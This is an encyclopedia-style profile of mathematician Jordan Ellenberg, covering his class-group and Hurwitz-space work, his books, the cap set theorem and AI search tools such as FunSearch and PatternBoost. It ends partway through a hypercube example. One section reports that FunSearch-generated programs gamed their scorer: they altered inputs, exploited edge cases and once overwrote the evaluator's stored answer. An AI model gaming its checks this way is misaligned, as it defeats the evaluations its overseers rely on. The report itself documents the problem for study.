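# Jordan Ellenberg: number theorist, author and collaborator on AI for mathematics

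## Who is Jordan Ellenberg, and what is he known for?

Jordan Ellenberg (born 1971) is an American number theorist, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of two popular books on mathematics, *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014) and *Shape* (2021). Most of his research is in arithmetic geometry, which studies equations in whole numbers through the shapes their solutions form. He shares credit for a 2016 theorem on cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain finite geometry with no three on a line. He later worked with Google DeepMind on FunSearch, a method in which a language model rewrites short programs and a scoring program keeps the best.

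### Education, posts and honors

Ellenberg competed for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad three times, winning gold in 1987 and 1989 and silver in 1988. At Harvard he was twice a Putnam Fellow, a title for the top scorers in the main mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

He graduated in 1993, spent a year on a master's degree in fiction writing at Johns Hopkins, and returned to Harvard in 1994 for a doctorate under the number theorist Barry Mazur. Andrew Wiles had just proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Ellenberg told Steve Nadis, for Quanta Magazine's *A Number Theorist Who Connects Math to Other Creative Pursuits* (2021), that no other part of mathematics seemed as exciting as number theory. After his doctorate, he held a postdoctoral position at Princeton. He joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2004, though on his university homepage, *Jordan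 S. Ellenberg*, he counts his time there from the fall of 2005. Since 2015 he has been the John D. MacArthur Professor of Mathematics, a named chair at Wisconsin that is unrelated to the MacArthur "genius grants".

Earlier in his career, Ellenberg held a Sloan Fellowship and a CAREER grant from the National Science Foundation. The American Mathematical Society chose him for its first class of fellows in 2012. He received a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2015 and a Simons Fellowship in 2018, and Cornell elected him an A.D. White Professor-at-Large in 2019. In 2013 he gave a plenary lecture titled "How to Count with Topology" at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, the largest mathematics conference in the world.

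### Class groups and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in a slightly larger number system. If the system includes $\sqrt{-5}$, for example, then 6 equals both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of those four factors breaks down any further. The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a given system. It is a finite group (a finite set with an addition-like operation), and it has a single element exactly when factorization is unique. Formally, its elements are classes of the system's ideals, which do factor uniquely, and two ideals belong to the same class if they differ only by multiplication by a single number.

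The class group of an imaginary quadratic field, a number system built from $\sqrt{-d}$, grows in size roughly like $\sqrt{d}$, but its structure is much harder to predict. In the 1970s Duncan Buell computed about a million of these class groups in FORTRAN on an IBM mainframe. Ellenberg (2026) says in *Recent progress around Cohen-Lenstra heuristics* that the same job takes 16.3 seconds on a present-day laptop. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra noticed in such data that 3 divides the size of the class group about 43 percent of the time, while a naive guess would be 33 percent. For 5, the figure was 23.5 percent, compared with a naive guess of 20 percent.

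Their explanation, published in the early 1980s, was that a group should turn up less often the more symmetries it has. Fix an odd prime $\ell$ and look only at the $\ell$-part of the class group, the part whose size is a power of $\ell$. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is that a given group $A$ occurs as this part with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{\prod_{i\ge 1}(1-\ell^{-i})}{|\mathrm{Aut}(A)|},$$

where $|\mathrm{Aut}(A)|$ is the number of ways to permute the elements of $A$ without disturbing its addition. There are two groups with nine elements. The cyclic one, $\mathbb{Z}/9$, has 6 such symmetries, and $\mathbb{Z}/3\times\mathbb{Z}/3$ has 48, so the first should appear eight times as often as the second. The trivial group has one symmetry, which leaves just the product on top. For $\ell=3$ that product is about 0.56, so 3 should divide the size of the class group 44 percent of the time.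 For 5 the prediction is 24 percent. Both fit the data well.

An equivalent statement turned out to be easier to work with. It concerns the surjections from the class group onto a fixed group $A$ of odd order, which are the maps that respect addition and reach every element of $A$. For every such $A$, the average number of surjections over all imaginary quadratic fields should be exactly 1. Number theorists call these averages moments, and together they determine the distribution.

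Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn in effect proved the average for $A=\mathbb{Z}/3$ in 1971, before the conjecture existed. Landesman writes in *Notes on the moments predicted by the Cohen-Lenstra heuristics* that even the case of 5 would be a major breakthrough. When Ellenberg surveyed the subject for the Séminaire Bourbaki in March 2026, 3 was the only odd prime for which anyone had computed such an average over the rational numbers. Nine months later, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the conjecture.

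### From counting to topology

Ellenberg, Akshay Venkatesh and Craig Westerland worked on a parallel version of the problem. Number theorists have long replaced whole numbers with polynomials in a variable $t$ whose coefficients come from a finite field, a number system with only $q$ elements. Instead of $\sqrt{-d}$, they adjoin the square root of a polynomial $f(t)$ without repeated factors. The resulting systems, called function fields, also have class groups, and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture has a natural counterpart for them. This lets number theorists use geometry, because the equation $y^2=f(t)$ describes a curve.

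In *Homological stability for Hurwitz spaces and the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture over function fields* (2009, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2016), Ellenberg, Venkatesh and Westerland began by restating the count. A surjection from the class group onto $A$ corresponds to a second curve that covers the first. Together, the two layers form a covering of the line, with a prescribed symmetry group, that branches at the $n$ roots of $f$. For a given $n$, all such coverings are the points of a geometric object called a Hurwitz space. So the total number of surjections, over all polynomials of degree $n$, equals the number of points on a Hurwitz space with coordinates in the finite field. Dividing by the number of polynomials gives the average that Cohen and Lenstra sought.

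The next step uses a formula of Grothendieck and Lefschetz, which expresses the number of points on such a space through its holes. Topologists count holes dimension by dimension, and the count in dimension $i$ is the $i$th Betti number. For a smooth connected space $X_n$ of dimension $n$ the main term in the formula is $q^n$, and the holes of dimension $i$ alter it by at most $q^{n-i/2}$ each. High-dimensional holes therefore matter little, provided there are not too many of them. If the $i$th Betti number never exceeds $C^i$, for some constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$, then the corrections, taken as fractions of $q^n$, are at most $r$, $r^2$, $r^3$ and so on, where $r=C/\sqrt{q}$. Once $q$ is larger than $C^2$, $r$ is below 1, and the number of points differs from $q^n$ by a fraction of at most

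$$r+r^2+r^3+\cdots=\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

With $C=10$, for instance, a finite field of about a million elements would bring the error down to around one percent.

The argument then depends on whether such a constant exists, since a Hurwitz space could in principle grow more and more complicated as $n$ increases. The paper's main theorem, which is purely topological, rules that out. It shows that there are whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $D$ such that the $p$th Betti number of the space with $n$ branch points equals that of the space with $n+D$ branch points whenever $n\ge ap+b$. As $n$ grows, the number of holes in each dimension therefore eventually follows a repeating pattern. Topologists call this homological stability and had proved it for many other families of spaces, but the usual methods did not cover Hurwitz spaces, which generally fall into several disconnected pieces. Ellenberg and his co-authors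 treated the pieces as elements of an algebraic system and reduced the difficulty to a question about that system. Randal-Williams (2019), in *Homology of Hurwitz spaces and the Cohen–Lenstra heuristic for function fields*, called the work a "breakthrough paper" and this method "a clever piece of homological algebra".

The theorem applies only when the set of permitted branching types does not break up as one passes to a smaller symmetry group. This condition fails for most of the coverings topologists had studied since Hurwitz, but it holds for the coverings that come from class groups.

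For fixed $q$, the proportion of imaginary quadratic function fields whose class group has $\ell$-part $A$ has an upper and a lower limit as $n$ grows. Ellenberg and colleagues proved that both limits approach the Cohen–Lenstra value as $q$ goes to infinity, as long as $q$ does not leave remainder 1 on division by $\ell$. (When it does, extra roots of unity in the base field change the expected distribution.) So once $q$ is large enough for a given $A$, a positive fraction of the fields have $A$ as the $\ell$-part of their class group. Jeff Achter had earlier obtained averages of this kind by letting $q$ grow first with $n$ held fixed. Taking $n$ to infinity first is closer to the original problem, where the base field never changes. The theorem did not establish the predicted proportion for any single value of $q$, or even that the upper and lower limits agree, because the error term shrinks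 as $q$ grows but does not disappear.

### After the 2016 theorem

Removing the error requires knowing both that the holes of a Hurwitz space settle down and what they settle down to. Ellenberg, Venkatesh and Westerland announced the answer in a 2012 sequel, *Homological stability for Hurwitz spaces and the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture over function fields, II*. Oscar Randal-Williams then found a serious mistake in the paper. The three could not repair the argument and withdrew the paper in November 2013.

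The gap stayed open for about a decade, until Landesman and Levy (2024) closed it in *The Cohen–Lenstra moments over function fields via the stable homology*. They showed that, in any given dimension and for large enough $n$, each connected piece of the relevant Hurwitz spaces has the same holes as the space of $n$ distinct points in the plane. That space is simple enough that its points can be counted exactly. For a fixed $q$, the only remaining discrepancies come from holes whose dimension rises with $n$, and their contribution shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. So for each group $A$ of odd order and every suitable $q$ above a bound that depends on $A$, the average number of surjections onto $A$ is exactly 1 in the imaginary case. Landesman and Levy knew of no other odd moment computed since 1988, for number fields or function fields.

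This falls short of the conjecture for function fields. For any given group, the theorem covers all but finitely many of the suitable $q$. But the conjecture fixes $q$, and for a fixed $q$ the theorem covers only finitely many groups, while the distribution depends on all of them. In his Bourbaki survey, Ellenberg called the extension to infinitely many moments for one fixed $q$ a major open problem. He also admitted there that, like most people in the field, he had thought of the prime 2, which the original conjecture leaves out, as a curious side problem that was less tractable than the rest. Alexander Smith has since worked out the whole distribution at 2 for imaginary quadratic extensions of the rationals, where the distribution at odd primes is still unknown.

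Ellenberg is still contributing to the function-field side. Ellenberg and Shusterman (2026), in *Averages of arithmetic functions over conductors of function fields*, a paper from January, count extensions of the polynomial world that branch at only one prime. Every extension with a given symmetry group comes with a polynomial, the product of the primes at which it branches. They showed that for large $q$ the share of extensions for which this polynomial is itself prime approaches

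$$\frac{q}{(q-1)\,n},$$

where $n$ is its degree. That is also the chance that a random polynomial of degree $n$ without repeated factors is prime. At degree 100 and large $q$, roughly one extension in a hundred branches at a single prime. The proof relies on Landesman and Levy's theorems together with a new result of its own on when holes of this kind vanish altogether. It is progress on an analogue of a conjecture by Nigel Boston and Nadya Markin, and the authors dedicated the paper to Boston, who died in 2024.

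Others have extended the 2016 method. Kim (2026), in *Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and vanishing of zeta functions for superelliptic curves*, extended the theorem from square roots of polynomials to $d$th roots. Ma (2026), in *Optimal homological stability*, studied how quickly the averages approach their limits. Ma proved that, for large $q$, the error in the average of the 7-torsion (the elements of the class group that vanish when multiplied by 7) shrinks at least about as fast as $X^{-1/4}$, where $X$ measures the size of the fields. The predicted rate of $X^{-5/14}$ is faster, but no earlier bound for any case beyond 3-torsion had come close.

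### The books

Ellenberg has written for general readers throughout this period. He wrote a novel, *The Grasshopper King* (2003), at Johns Hopkins, and started the column "Do the Math" for Slate in 2001 and a blog, Quomodocumque, in 2007. His third book on mathematics, *Don't Be Too Sure*, is about uncertainty and will appear in May 2027.

*How Not to Be Wrong* argues that mathematics is an extension of common sense. On this view, a formula makes precise the reasoning that people already partly do, which lets them take it further without making mistakes. The opening chapters criticize the assumption that every relationship is a straight line. A tax rate of zero raises no money, and a rate of 100 percent raises hardly any because nobody would bother to earn, so revenue must rise and then fall in between. Whether a tax cut brings in more money therefore depends on where a country already is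 on the curve, and an argument that ignores this is wrong whichever party makes it. A later chapter applies the same lesson to a forecast that extended a rising trend in obesity until it included every American.

The longest worked example is a lottery. Lotteries are usually a bad bet, as common sense holds. Massachusetts ran a game called Cash WinFall, in which players paid $2 and picked six numbers out of 46. If the jackpot passed $2 million and nobody won it, the state spread the money over the smaller prizes. Ellenberg calculates the average value of a ticket for one such drawing, in February 2005, by multiplying each prize by the chance of winning it and adding up the results.

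| Numbers matched | Chance | Prize (dollars) | Average value per ticket (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 39,000 | 50,000 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1 in 800 | 2,385 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 1 in 47 | 60 | 1.27 |

The total is 5.53 dollars for a 2-dollar ticket, even without the jackpot. But about 44 tickets in 45 won no money, so a person who bought one would almost certainly have lost. Only someone who bought thousands of tickets could count on results near the average, and several betting groups did this, including one started by MIT students. The example illustrates the book's thesis well. The rule that lotteries are for suckers still generally holds, but the calculation shows what the rule depends on and when it stops being true.

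The book was a bestseller in the United States and Britain, and Bill Gates put it on his 2016 summer reading list. In The Washington Post, the mathematician and novelist Manil Suri called it "brilliantly engaging" and said he especially enjoyed how nimbly it moves between topics.

*Shape* makes a similar case for geometry, a subject Ellenberg disliked at school. He writes that geometry is "the cilantro of math" because nobody is neutral about it, a line he repeated in his 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He objected to the classroom routine of theorem, statement and proof, which he regards as a tiny part of the subject. In the wider sense, geometry is any reasoning about what is near to what, including things that aren't places, such as electoral maps.

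A party that wins eight of a state's ten seats with half of the votes may have benefited from a rigged map, but a neutral map might also produce a lopsided result if the other party's voters crowd into a few cities. The fair comparison is with the other maps the state could have drawn, but there are far too many to list. Ellenberg gets around this with a random walk, which starts with one legal map and repeatedly makes a small random change. He explained the principle to Quanta Magazine with the numbers from 1 to 100. Nobody could write down all their orderings, but a thousand swaps of randomly chosen pairs leave them in a pretty random order. A long enough walk among maps likewise yields a workable sample. If nearly all the sampled maps give the party between four and six seats on the same votes, the state's geography does not explain its eight seats.

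The method can establish that a map is an outlier, but courts and legislatures have to decide how extreme an outlier the law should tolerate. In 2019 Ellenberg and ten other mathematicians presented the argument to the US Supreme Court in a brief on gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for partisan advantage. The justices ruled on other grounds and did not take up the argument, which he described to Quanta Magazine as "kind of a bummer".

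## What is the cap set problem, and how did it lead to work with DeepMind?

Ellenberg's 2016 theorem on cap sets is in combinatorics, outside his usual field of number theory. The card game SET contains a small case of the cap set problem. A SET deck has 81 cards. Each card shows one, two or three copies of a symbol, which comes in three shapes, three colors and three shadings. Three cards form a "set" if each of these four features is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards.

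Numbering the three options for each feature 0, 1 and 2 turns the game into geometry. Each card becomes a list of four numbers, which is a point in four-dimensional space over the three-element field, where arithmetic wraps around so that $1+2=0$. Three numbers in this field add up to 0 exactly when they are all equal or all different. So three cards form a set exactly when their points add up to 0 in every coordinate, which is also the condition for three different points to lie on a line. A collection of cards without a set is therefore a cap set in four dimensions, and cap sets in $n$ dimensions use lists of $n$ numbers.

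The largest cap sets in dimensions 1 to 6 have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, according to a table in Holden (2026), *Large caps in F_3^9 and F_3^11*. Nobody knows the exact maximum in any higher dimension, so mathematicians also ask how fast the maximum grows. In $n$ dimensions it grows roughly like $c^n$ for some constant $c$, which they are trying to determine.

Constructing large cap sets gives lower bounds on $c$. The points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, because three such coordinates add up to 0 modulo 3 only if they are equal. There are $2^n$ of these points, so $c$ is at least 2. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension, whose size is the product of the two sizes. Repeated products of the 20-card example give $c \ge 20^{1/4} \approx 2.115$, and the 112-point set in dimension 6 gives about 2.196. Hametner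 and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that no single cap set reaches the best possible rate by products alone, and the record constructions use more intricate combinations.

An upper bound is a proof that no cap set can exceed a given size. The space has $3^n$ points, so $c$ is at most 3. In 1982 Tom Brown and Joe Buhler proved that the share of the space a cap set can fill shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Roy Meshulam later showed that the share is at most about $1/n$, and Michael Bateman and Nets Katz improved this slightly, to $1/n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$. But none of these results showed that $c$ is less than 3. Mathematicians disagreed about what the answer should be. Terence Tao once called the problem "perhaps my favorite open question".

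### The 2016 theorem

In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach solved a related problem, in which each coordinate takes four values and arithmetic wraps around at 4. They encoded the problem in polynomials of low degree and counted the polynomials. Within a couple of weeks Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt, a mathematician at Delft, had each independently adapted the argument to cap sets. Their papers were so similar that they merged them into *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016), a five-page paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*. It proves that $c$ is less than 2.756.

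Tao soon found a more symmetric way to write the proof, which Croot, Lev and Pach (2024) describe in *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem*. Let $A$ be a cap set, and for any three points $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $A$ define

$$F(x,y,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-(x_i+y_i+z_i)^2\bigr).$$

In the three-element field, the square of any nonzero number is 1, so each factor is 1 if its three coordinates add up to 0, and 0 otherwise. Therefore $F$ is 1 when $x+y+z=0$, and 0 otherwise. Since $A$ contains no lines, three points $x$, $y$ and $z$ in $A$ can add up to 0 only when $x=y=z$. The values of $F$ on $A$ therefore form a cube of numbers, with ones along the main diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

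The next step is to write $F$ as a sum of simple pieces called slices. A slice is a function of one of the three points multiplied by a function of the other two, such as $g(x)\,h(y,z)$. Tao proved that a diagonal cube like this one cannot be a sum of fewer than $|A|$ slices, where $|A|$ is the number of points in $A$. (Similarly, an identity matrix with $|A|$ rows has rank $|A|$.) So if $F$ is a sum of few slices, $A$ must be small.

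It does split into few slices. Each of the $n$ factors has degree 2, so multiplying them out gives monomials of total degree at most $2n$. The variables of $x$, $y$ and $z$ share this degree, and at least one of the three points must account for no more than a third of it, which is $2n/3$. Take the monomials in which $x$ does, and group together those with the same $x$-part. Each group is one slice. Then treat the remaining monomials in the same way, using $y$ and then $z$. Let $N$ be the number of monomials in $n$ variables that have degree at most $2n/3$ and no exponent above 2. The procedure uses at most $3N$ slices, so

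$$|A|\le 3N.$$

For SET, $n$ is 4 and $2n/3$ is a little under 3, so $N$ counts the monomials of degree 0, 1 and 2. There are $1+4+10=15$ of them, and the proof shows that a collection without a set has at most 45 cards. The true maximum is 20, so the bound is weak here, but it becomes powerful in high dimensions.

To estimate $N$ for large $n$, expand $(1+t+t^2)^n$. The coefficient of $t^k$ is the number of monomials of degree $k$. If $t$ lies between 0 and 1, dividing the expansion by $t^{2n/3}$ leaves every term with $k\le 2n/3$ at least as large as its coefficient. Therefore

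$$N\le\left(\frac{1+t+t^2}{t^{2/3}}\right)^{n}.$$

This holds for every such $t$, so one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $4t^2+t-2=0$, so $t=(\sqrt{33}-1)/8\approx 0.593$. The expression in brackets is then 2.7551. In 100 dimensions, a cap set therefore fills at most 0.06 percent of the space.

Ellenberg and Gijswijt reached the same $3N$ bound with ordinary matrices. They took a polynomial $P$ of degree at most $4n/3$ that vanishes everywhere except possibly at the negatives of points in $A$. The sum of two different points of $A$ is never the negative of a point in $A$, since that would put three points of $A$ on a line. The matrix with entries $P(a+b)$, for $a$ and $b$ in $A$, is therefore zero off the diagonal. Splitting each monomial of $P(a+b)$ into a factor in $a$ and a factor in $b$ shows that the matrix has rank at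 most $2N$. Counting the available polynomials adds the remaining $N$ to the bound.

The theorem had consequences almost at once. Gil Kalai pointed out that it settled a conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi on sunflowers, which are triples of sets where each pair has the same elements in common. Another group used the method to rule out one approach to faster matrix multiplication. Ellenberg found it humbling that such a simple technique had solved the problem, according to *Professor Makes Breakthrough in Cap Set Problem*, a news article that Georgia Tech reposted.

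### From combinatorics to machine learning

Ellenberg was already interested in machine learning by April 2020, when he gave a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton called *Vignettes about pure mathematics and machine learning*. In the abstract he wrote that years of conversations with engineers and computer scientists had left him "pretty sold on the idea" that the field was full of questions for pure mathematicians. He was then asking what mathematicians could do for machine learning, whereas the work with DeepMind used machine learning on a mathematical problem.

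It is not clear how that collaboration began. Ellenberg and his co-authors do not explain it in their paper, nor did the Simons Institute in its notice for a public lecture he gave on the project. The choice of problem is easier to understand. A computer can quickly check a proposed cap set, but there are around $3^{1600}$ possibilities to search in dimension 8. Ellenberg had also helped prove the best upper bound.

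### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". The method looks for a short program that builds a good cap set, rather than searching through the sets themselves.

Most of the program is a skeleton that the researchers write once and never change. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority among those that would not complete a line. The result is always a cap set, but its size depends on the order in which the points go in. A separate priority function sets that order by assigning each point a number. The LLM rewrites only this function, which at the start gives every point the same number.

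FunSearch begins each round by building a prompt from two earlier priority functions, labeling the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1. It then adds the header for version 2 and leaves the body empty. The LLM fills in the missing code, usually by combining or varying the first two versions. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it by the size of the cap set it builds. FunSearch discards the program if it crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output, and otherwise adds it to the pool of programs used in later prompts.

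A pool like this can fill up with minor variations on one mediocre idea. To prevent this, the team divided it into separate groups, called islands, which evolve independently. Every four hours FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it clusters programs that have the same scores on every test input, and picks cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

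$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is high, weak clusters still have a reasonable chance of being chosen. As programs accumulate, $T$ falls and the strongest clusters are chosen more often, until $T$ jumps back up and the cycle repeats. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

The LLM was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code but not on cap sets. The team preferred a fast model to a better but slower one because the method relied on many samples, on the order of a million for its results. A typical experiment ran 15 copies of the sampling program alongside 150 evaluators.

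### The results

In dimension 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only four of 140 runs reached that size. The new set did not improve the lower bound on the growth rate, because $512^{1/8}$ is about 2.181, less than the 2.196 that the old 112-point set gives.

To improve the growth rate, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the same method on admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, all with the same length and the same number of nonzero entries. No two strings have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions, and any three strings have some position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

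FunSearch found an admissible set of maximum size for strings of length 12 with seven nonzero entries. The set has one string for each of the 792 ways to place those entries, and it raised the lower bound on $c$ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The search was much more dependable here, as every run on admissible sets beat the old bound and 60 percent of the runs at length 12 found a set of maximum size.

The larger gain came after the researchers read the winning program. It handled the 12 positions in four groups of three, and rotating the entries within any group left a string's priority unchanged. The researchers found that the admissible set had the same symmetry. A group of three positions can hold 27 combinations, but only 11 if rotations count as the same, so with four groups the search covers 14,641 families of strings instead of 531,441 separate strings. The team then restricted FunSearch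 to symmetric sets, which made it feasible to search longer strings. At length 24 it found an admissible set of 237,984 strings, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202.

The symmetry was visible in the program because the code used only each position's remainder on division by 4. In principle, someone could also have found it in a list of the strings, but they would have had to suspect it first. FunSearch's bias toward short programs also helps, since a symmetric object usually takes less code to describe. Ellenberg, one of the paper's twelve authors, said the programs were "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" and added, "When I study them, I learn something."

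*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch as a form of enumerative search, which generates candidates and tests them, and gives reasons to suspect that it would miss some simple priority functions. The FunSearch researchers regarded the LLM as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and thought it used little context about the problem. On both accounts, the discovery came from the whole process, including the people who read its output, rather than from the LLM alone.

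The method is also limited to problems where an evaluator can distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. Cap sets can be compared by size, but the team saw no comparable way to grade an unfinished proof. FunSearch could therefore raise the lower bound but not lower Ellenberg and Gijswijt's upper bound.

### Programs that gamed the score

Alexander Novikov, another FunSearch author, later described what went wrong during the project. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers. Some programs altered their own inputs or global variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or identical vectors that triggered edge cases in the scoring. Once, FunSearch found the correct answer that the evaluator kept in memory for comparison and changed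 it to something easier to match.

Novikov thinks this problem is particularly likely when LLM-written code is scored by running it. The program and its evaluator run on the same computer, so a flaw in the evaluator gives the program another way to get a high score. The cap set results avoid this problem because anyone can check them without the original evaluator. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, and each pair has exactly one third point on its line. The check only has to confirm that none of those third points is in the set.

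### Records since 2023

Romera-Paredes and colleagues called their FunSearch bound the largest improvement in 20 years. Yves Edel's 2004 bound of 2.2174 had stood until Fred Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 shortly before FunSearch. By August 2024, Croot and colleagues were citing a higher bound of 2.2208 by Eric Naslund. A year later, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, used another LLM-guided search to find longer admissible strings. They presented their 2.2203 as a new lower bound, although it was higher than FunSearch's bound but lower than Naslund's.

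The best lower bound is now 2.2292, which Lu (2026) proved in the November paper *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*.

| Author | Year | Lower bound on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edel | 2004 | 2.2174 |
| Tyrrell | 2023 | 2.2180 |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues (FunSearch) | 2023 | 2.2202 |
| Naslund | 2024 | 2.2208, later 2.22175 |
| Zhai and colleagues (*X-evolve*) | 2025 | 2.2203 |
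| Lu | 2026 | 2.2292 |

Lu's gain over Naslund is more than three times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell, and came from a new kind of construction. Earlier methods required the building blocks to be free of lines. Lu allowed seven-dimensional blocks that contain lines, and labeled the points so that three of them can add up to zero only if their labels agree. Filling in the remaining coordinates from a cap set then removes the lines. The labels come from a family of 352 sets without sunflowers. Work on cap sets had led to an upper bound for the sunflower problem in 2016, and sunflower-free sets have now helped improve the lower bound for cap sets. Each new bound also improves the construction, and Lu repeated the cycle nine times.

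In dimension 8, the 512-point set is still the record, and mathematicians now understand it better. The 2023 team had noticed that its program compared entries at mirror-image positions, and that the set resembled the 112-point one Raymond Hill found in 1973. Holden has since turned this into a general rule. If a cap set of $s$ points stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign, and both coordinates are zero in $c_0$ of those points, then it can be used to build a cap set with $4(s+c_0)$ points in two more dimensions. Hill's set has $s=112$ and $c_0=16$, which gives 512, and the result is equivalent to FunSearch's set. Applying the rule to a 236-point set in dimension 7 gives 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. Holden also raised the record in dimension 11 from 5,504 to 5,744 by a different method. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, code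 and help with the manuscript.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is not among the record holders for the growth rate. It can write code in any programming language, while FunSearch concentrated on Python. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) credits it with an improved upper bound for a problem of Erdős on overlapping sets. In a close relative of the cap set problem, the goal is to find a large region of a square, with opposite edges joined, whose points can be removed one at a time without ever removing the midpoint of two that remain. Adam Zsolt Wagner reported in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found many regions with an area of about 7/24, or 0.2917, matching the best value people had found, but none larger. Elsholtz and Roth (2026) later constructed one with an area of 0.2943 in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*.

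For cap sets, the upper bound on the growth rate is still the 2.7551 that Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2016.

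## How do the tools he helped build for other mathematicians work?

After FunSearch, Ellenberg worked on two more search tools, which grew partly out of a Harvard program on mathematics and machine learning in the fall of 2024. He and his collaborators wanted mathematicians to be able to use them without machine learning expertise or industrial computing power. *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains a small transformer from scratch for each problem. The other tool is an open version of FunSearch that works with almost any commercial LLM.

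### PatternBoost on a small problem

PatternBoost alternates between two steps. A local search makes small changes to a mathematical object for as long as they improve it. A transformer then trains on the best objects and generates similar ones, which become the starting points for the next local search. Charton and colleagues compare this to bicycle design, in which each maker refines a bike through small adjustments and the next designer learns from all the good bikes on the road.

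Their worked example asks how many edges a graph with 20 vertices can have if no three edges form a triangle. Mathematicians have long known the answer. Split the vertices into two groups of ten and join each vertex to everything in the other group, which gives $10\times 10=100$ edges. PatternBoost receives no hint of this. It has only a local search and a score, such as

$$\text{score}=\text{edges}-2\times\text{triangles}.$$

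Deleting one edge of a triangle loses one point and gains at least two, so the highest-scoring graphs contain no triangles. The local search deletes edges until no triangles remain, each time choosing an edge that lies in the most triangles. Then it adds random edges until any further edge would create a triangle.

The team ran this search 40,000 times, starting from an empty graph. The most common result was about 66 edges, and two runs reached 99. A graph that gets stuck at 99 has groups of 9 and 11 vertices. A search that makes only small improvements cannot improve this graph, because it would have to move a vertex from the larger group to the smaller one, which means deleting nine edges before adding ten.

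The team used the best quarter of the graphs as training data. A graph with 20 vertices has 190 possible edges, so they wrote each graph as a string of 190 zeros and ones and compressed common patterns into single tokens. They trained a tiny two-layer transformer to predict the next token, then used it to generate 100,000 new strings. Only 37,000 had the right length to describe a graph. When the local search started from those 37,000, it reached the optimal 100 edges 46 times. After five more rounds, nearly all the new graphs consisted of two groups of vertices, usually equal in size, with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other.

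Neither step works well alone. The local search never reached 100 edges in its first 40,000 attempts. When the team left out the local search and trained the transformer only on its own best output, the largest triangle-free graph after 50 rounds had 48 edges. The transformer can learn the overall division into two groups but makes small mistakes, which the local search then repairs.

### Three research problems

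The method was less successful when the team ruled out squares (loops of four edges) instead of triangles. With 33 vertices, the maximum is 96 edges. Fifty million local searches from an empty graph reached 89, and PatternBoost with the tiny transformer reached 91 after the same number of searches. With a larger transformer, it found a graph with 96 edges after 116.5 million searches. At 40 vertices, the best PatternBoost graph had 117 edges, well short of the known maximum of 127.

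PatternBoost came much closer to human work on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The permanent of a 25-by-25 grid is the number of ways to choose 25 ones, with one in every row and every column. The goal is to make the permanent as large as possible while avoiding any three ones in different rows and columns where, reading down, the first is farthest right, the second farthest left and the third in between. Simple local search reached a permanent of 641,000, and PatternBoost reached 5,101,230 with almost no information specific to the problem. That was within 2 percent of the 5,200,384 reached by a specialized search that the team spent two weeks on and built from their own ideas about the problem.

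Its most striking result concerned hypercubes. The corners of a $d$-dimensional cube are the strings of $d$ zeros and ones, and an edge joins two strings that differ in one place. The corners farthest apart are $d$ steps from each other, so the cube has diameter $d$. The problem was to find how many edges one can delete without increasing the diameter.

The standard construction takes two opposite corners, all zeros and all ones, and keeps an edge from every other corner toward each of them. Two corners with $a$ and $b$ ones are then connected by a path of $a+b$ steps through the all-zeros corner and a path of $2d-a-b$ steps through the all-ones corner. The two lengths add up to $2d$, so one of the paths takes at most $d$ steps.

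In six dimensions there are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 corners with zero to six ones. Between two neighboring levels, the construction needs at least one edge for each corner on the larger level, for a total of

$$6+15+20+20+15+6=82.$$

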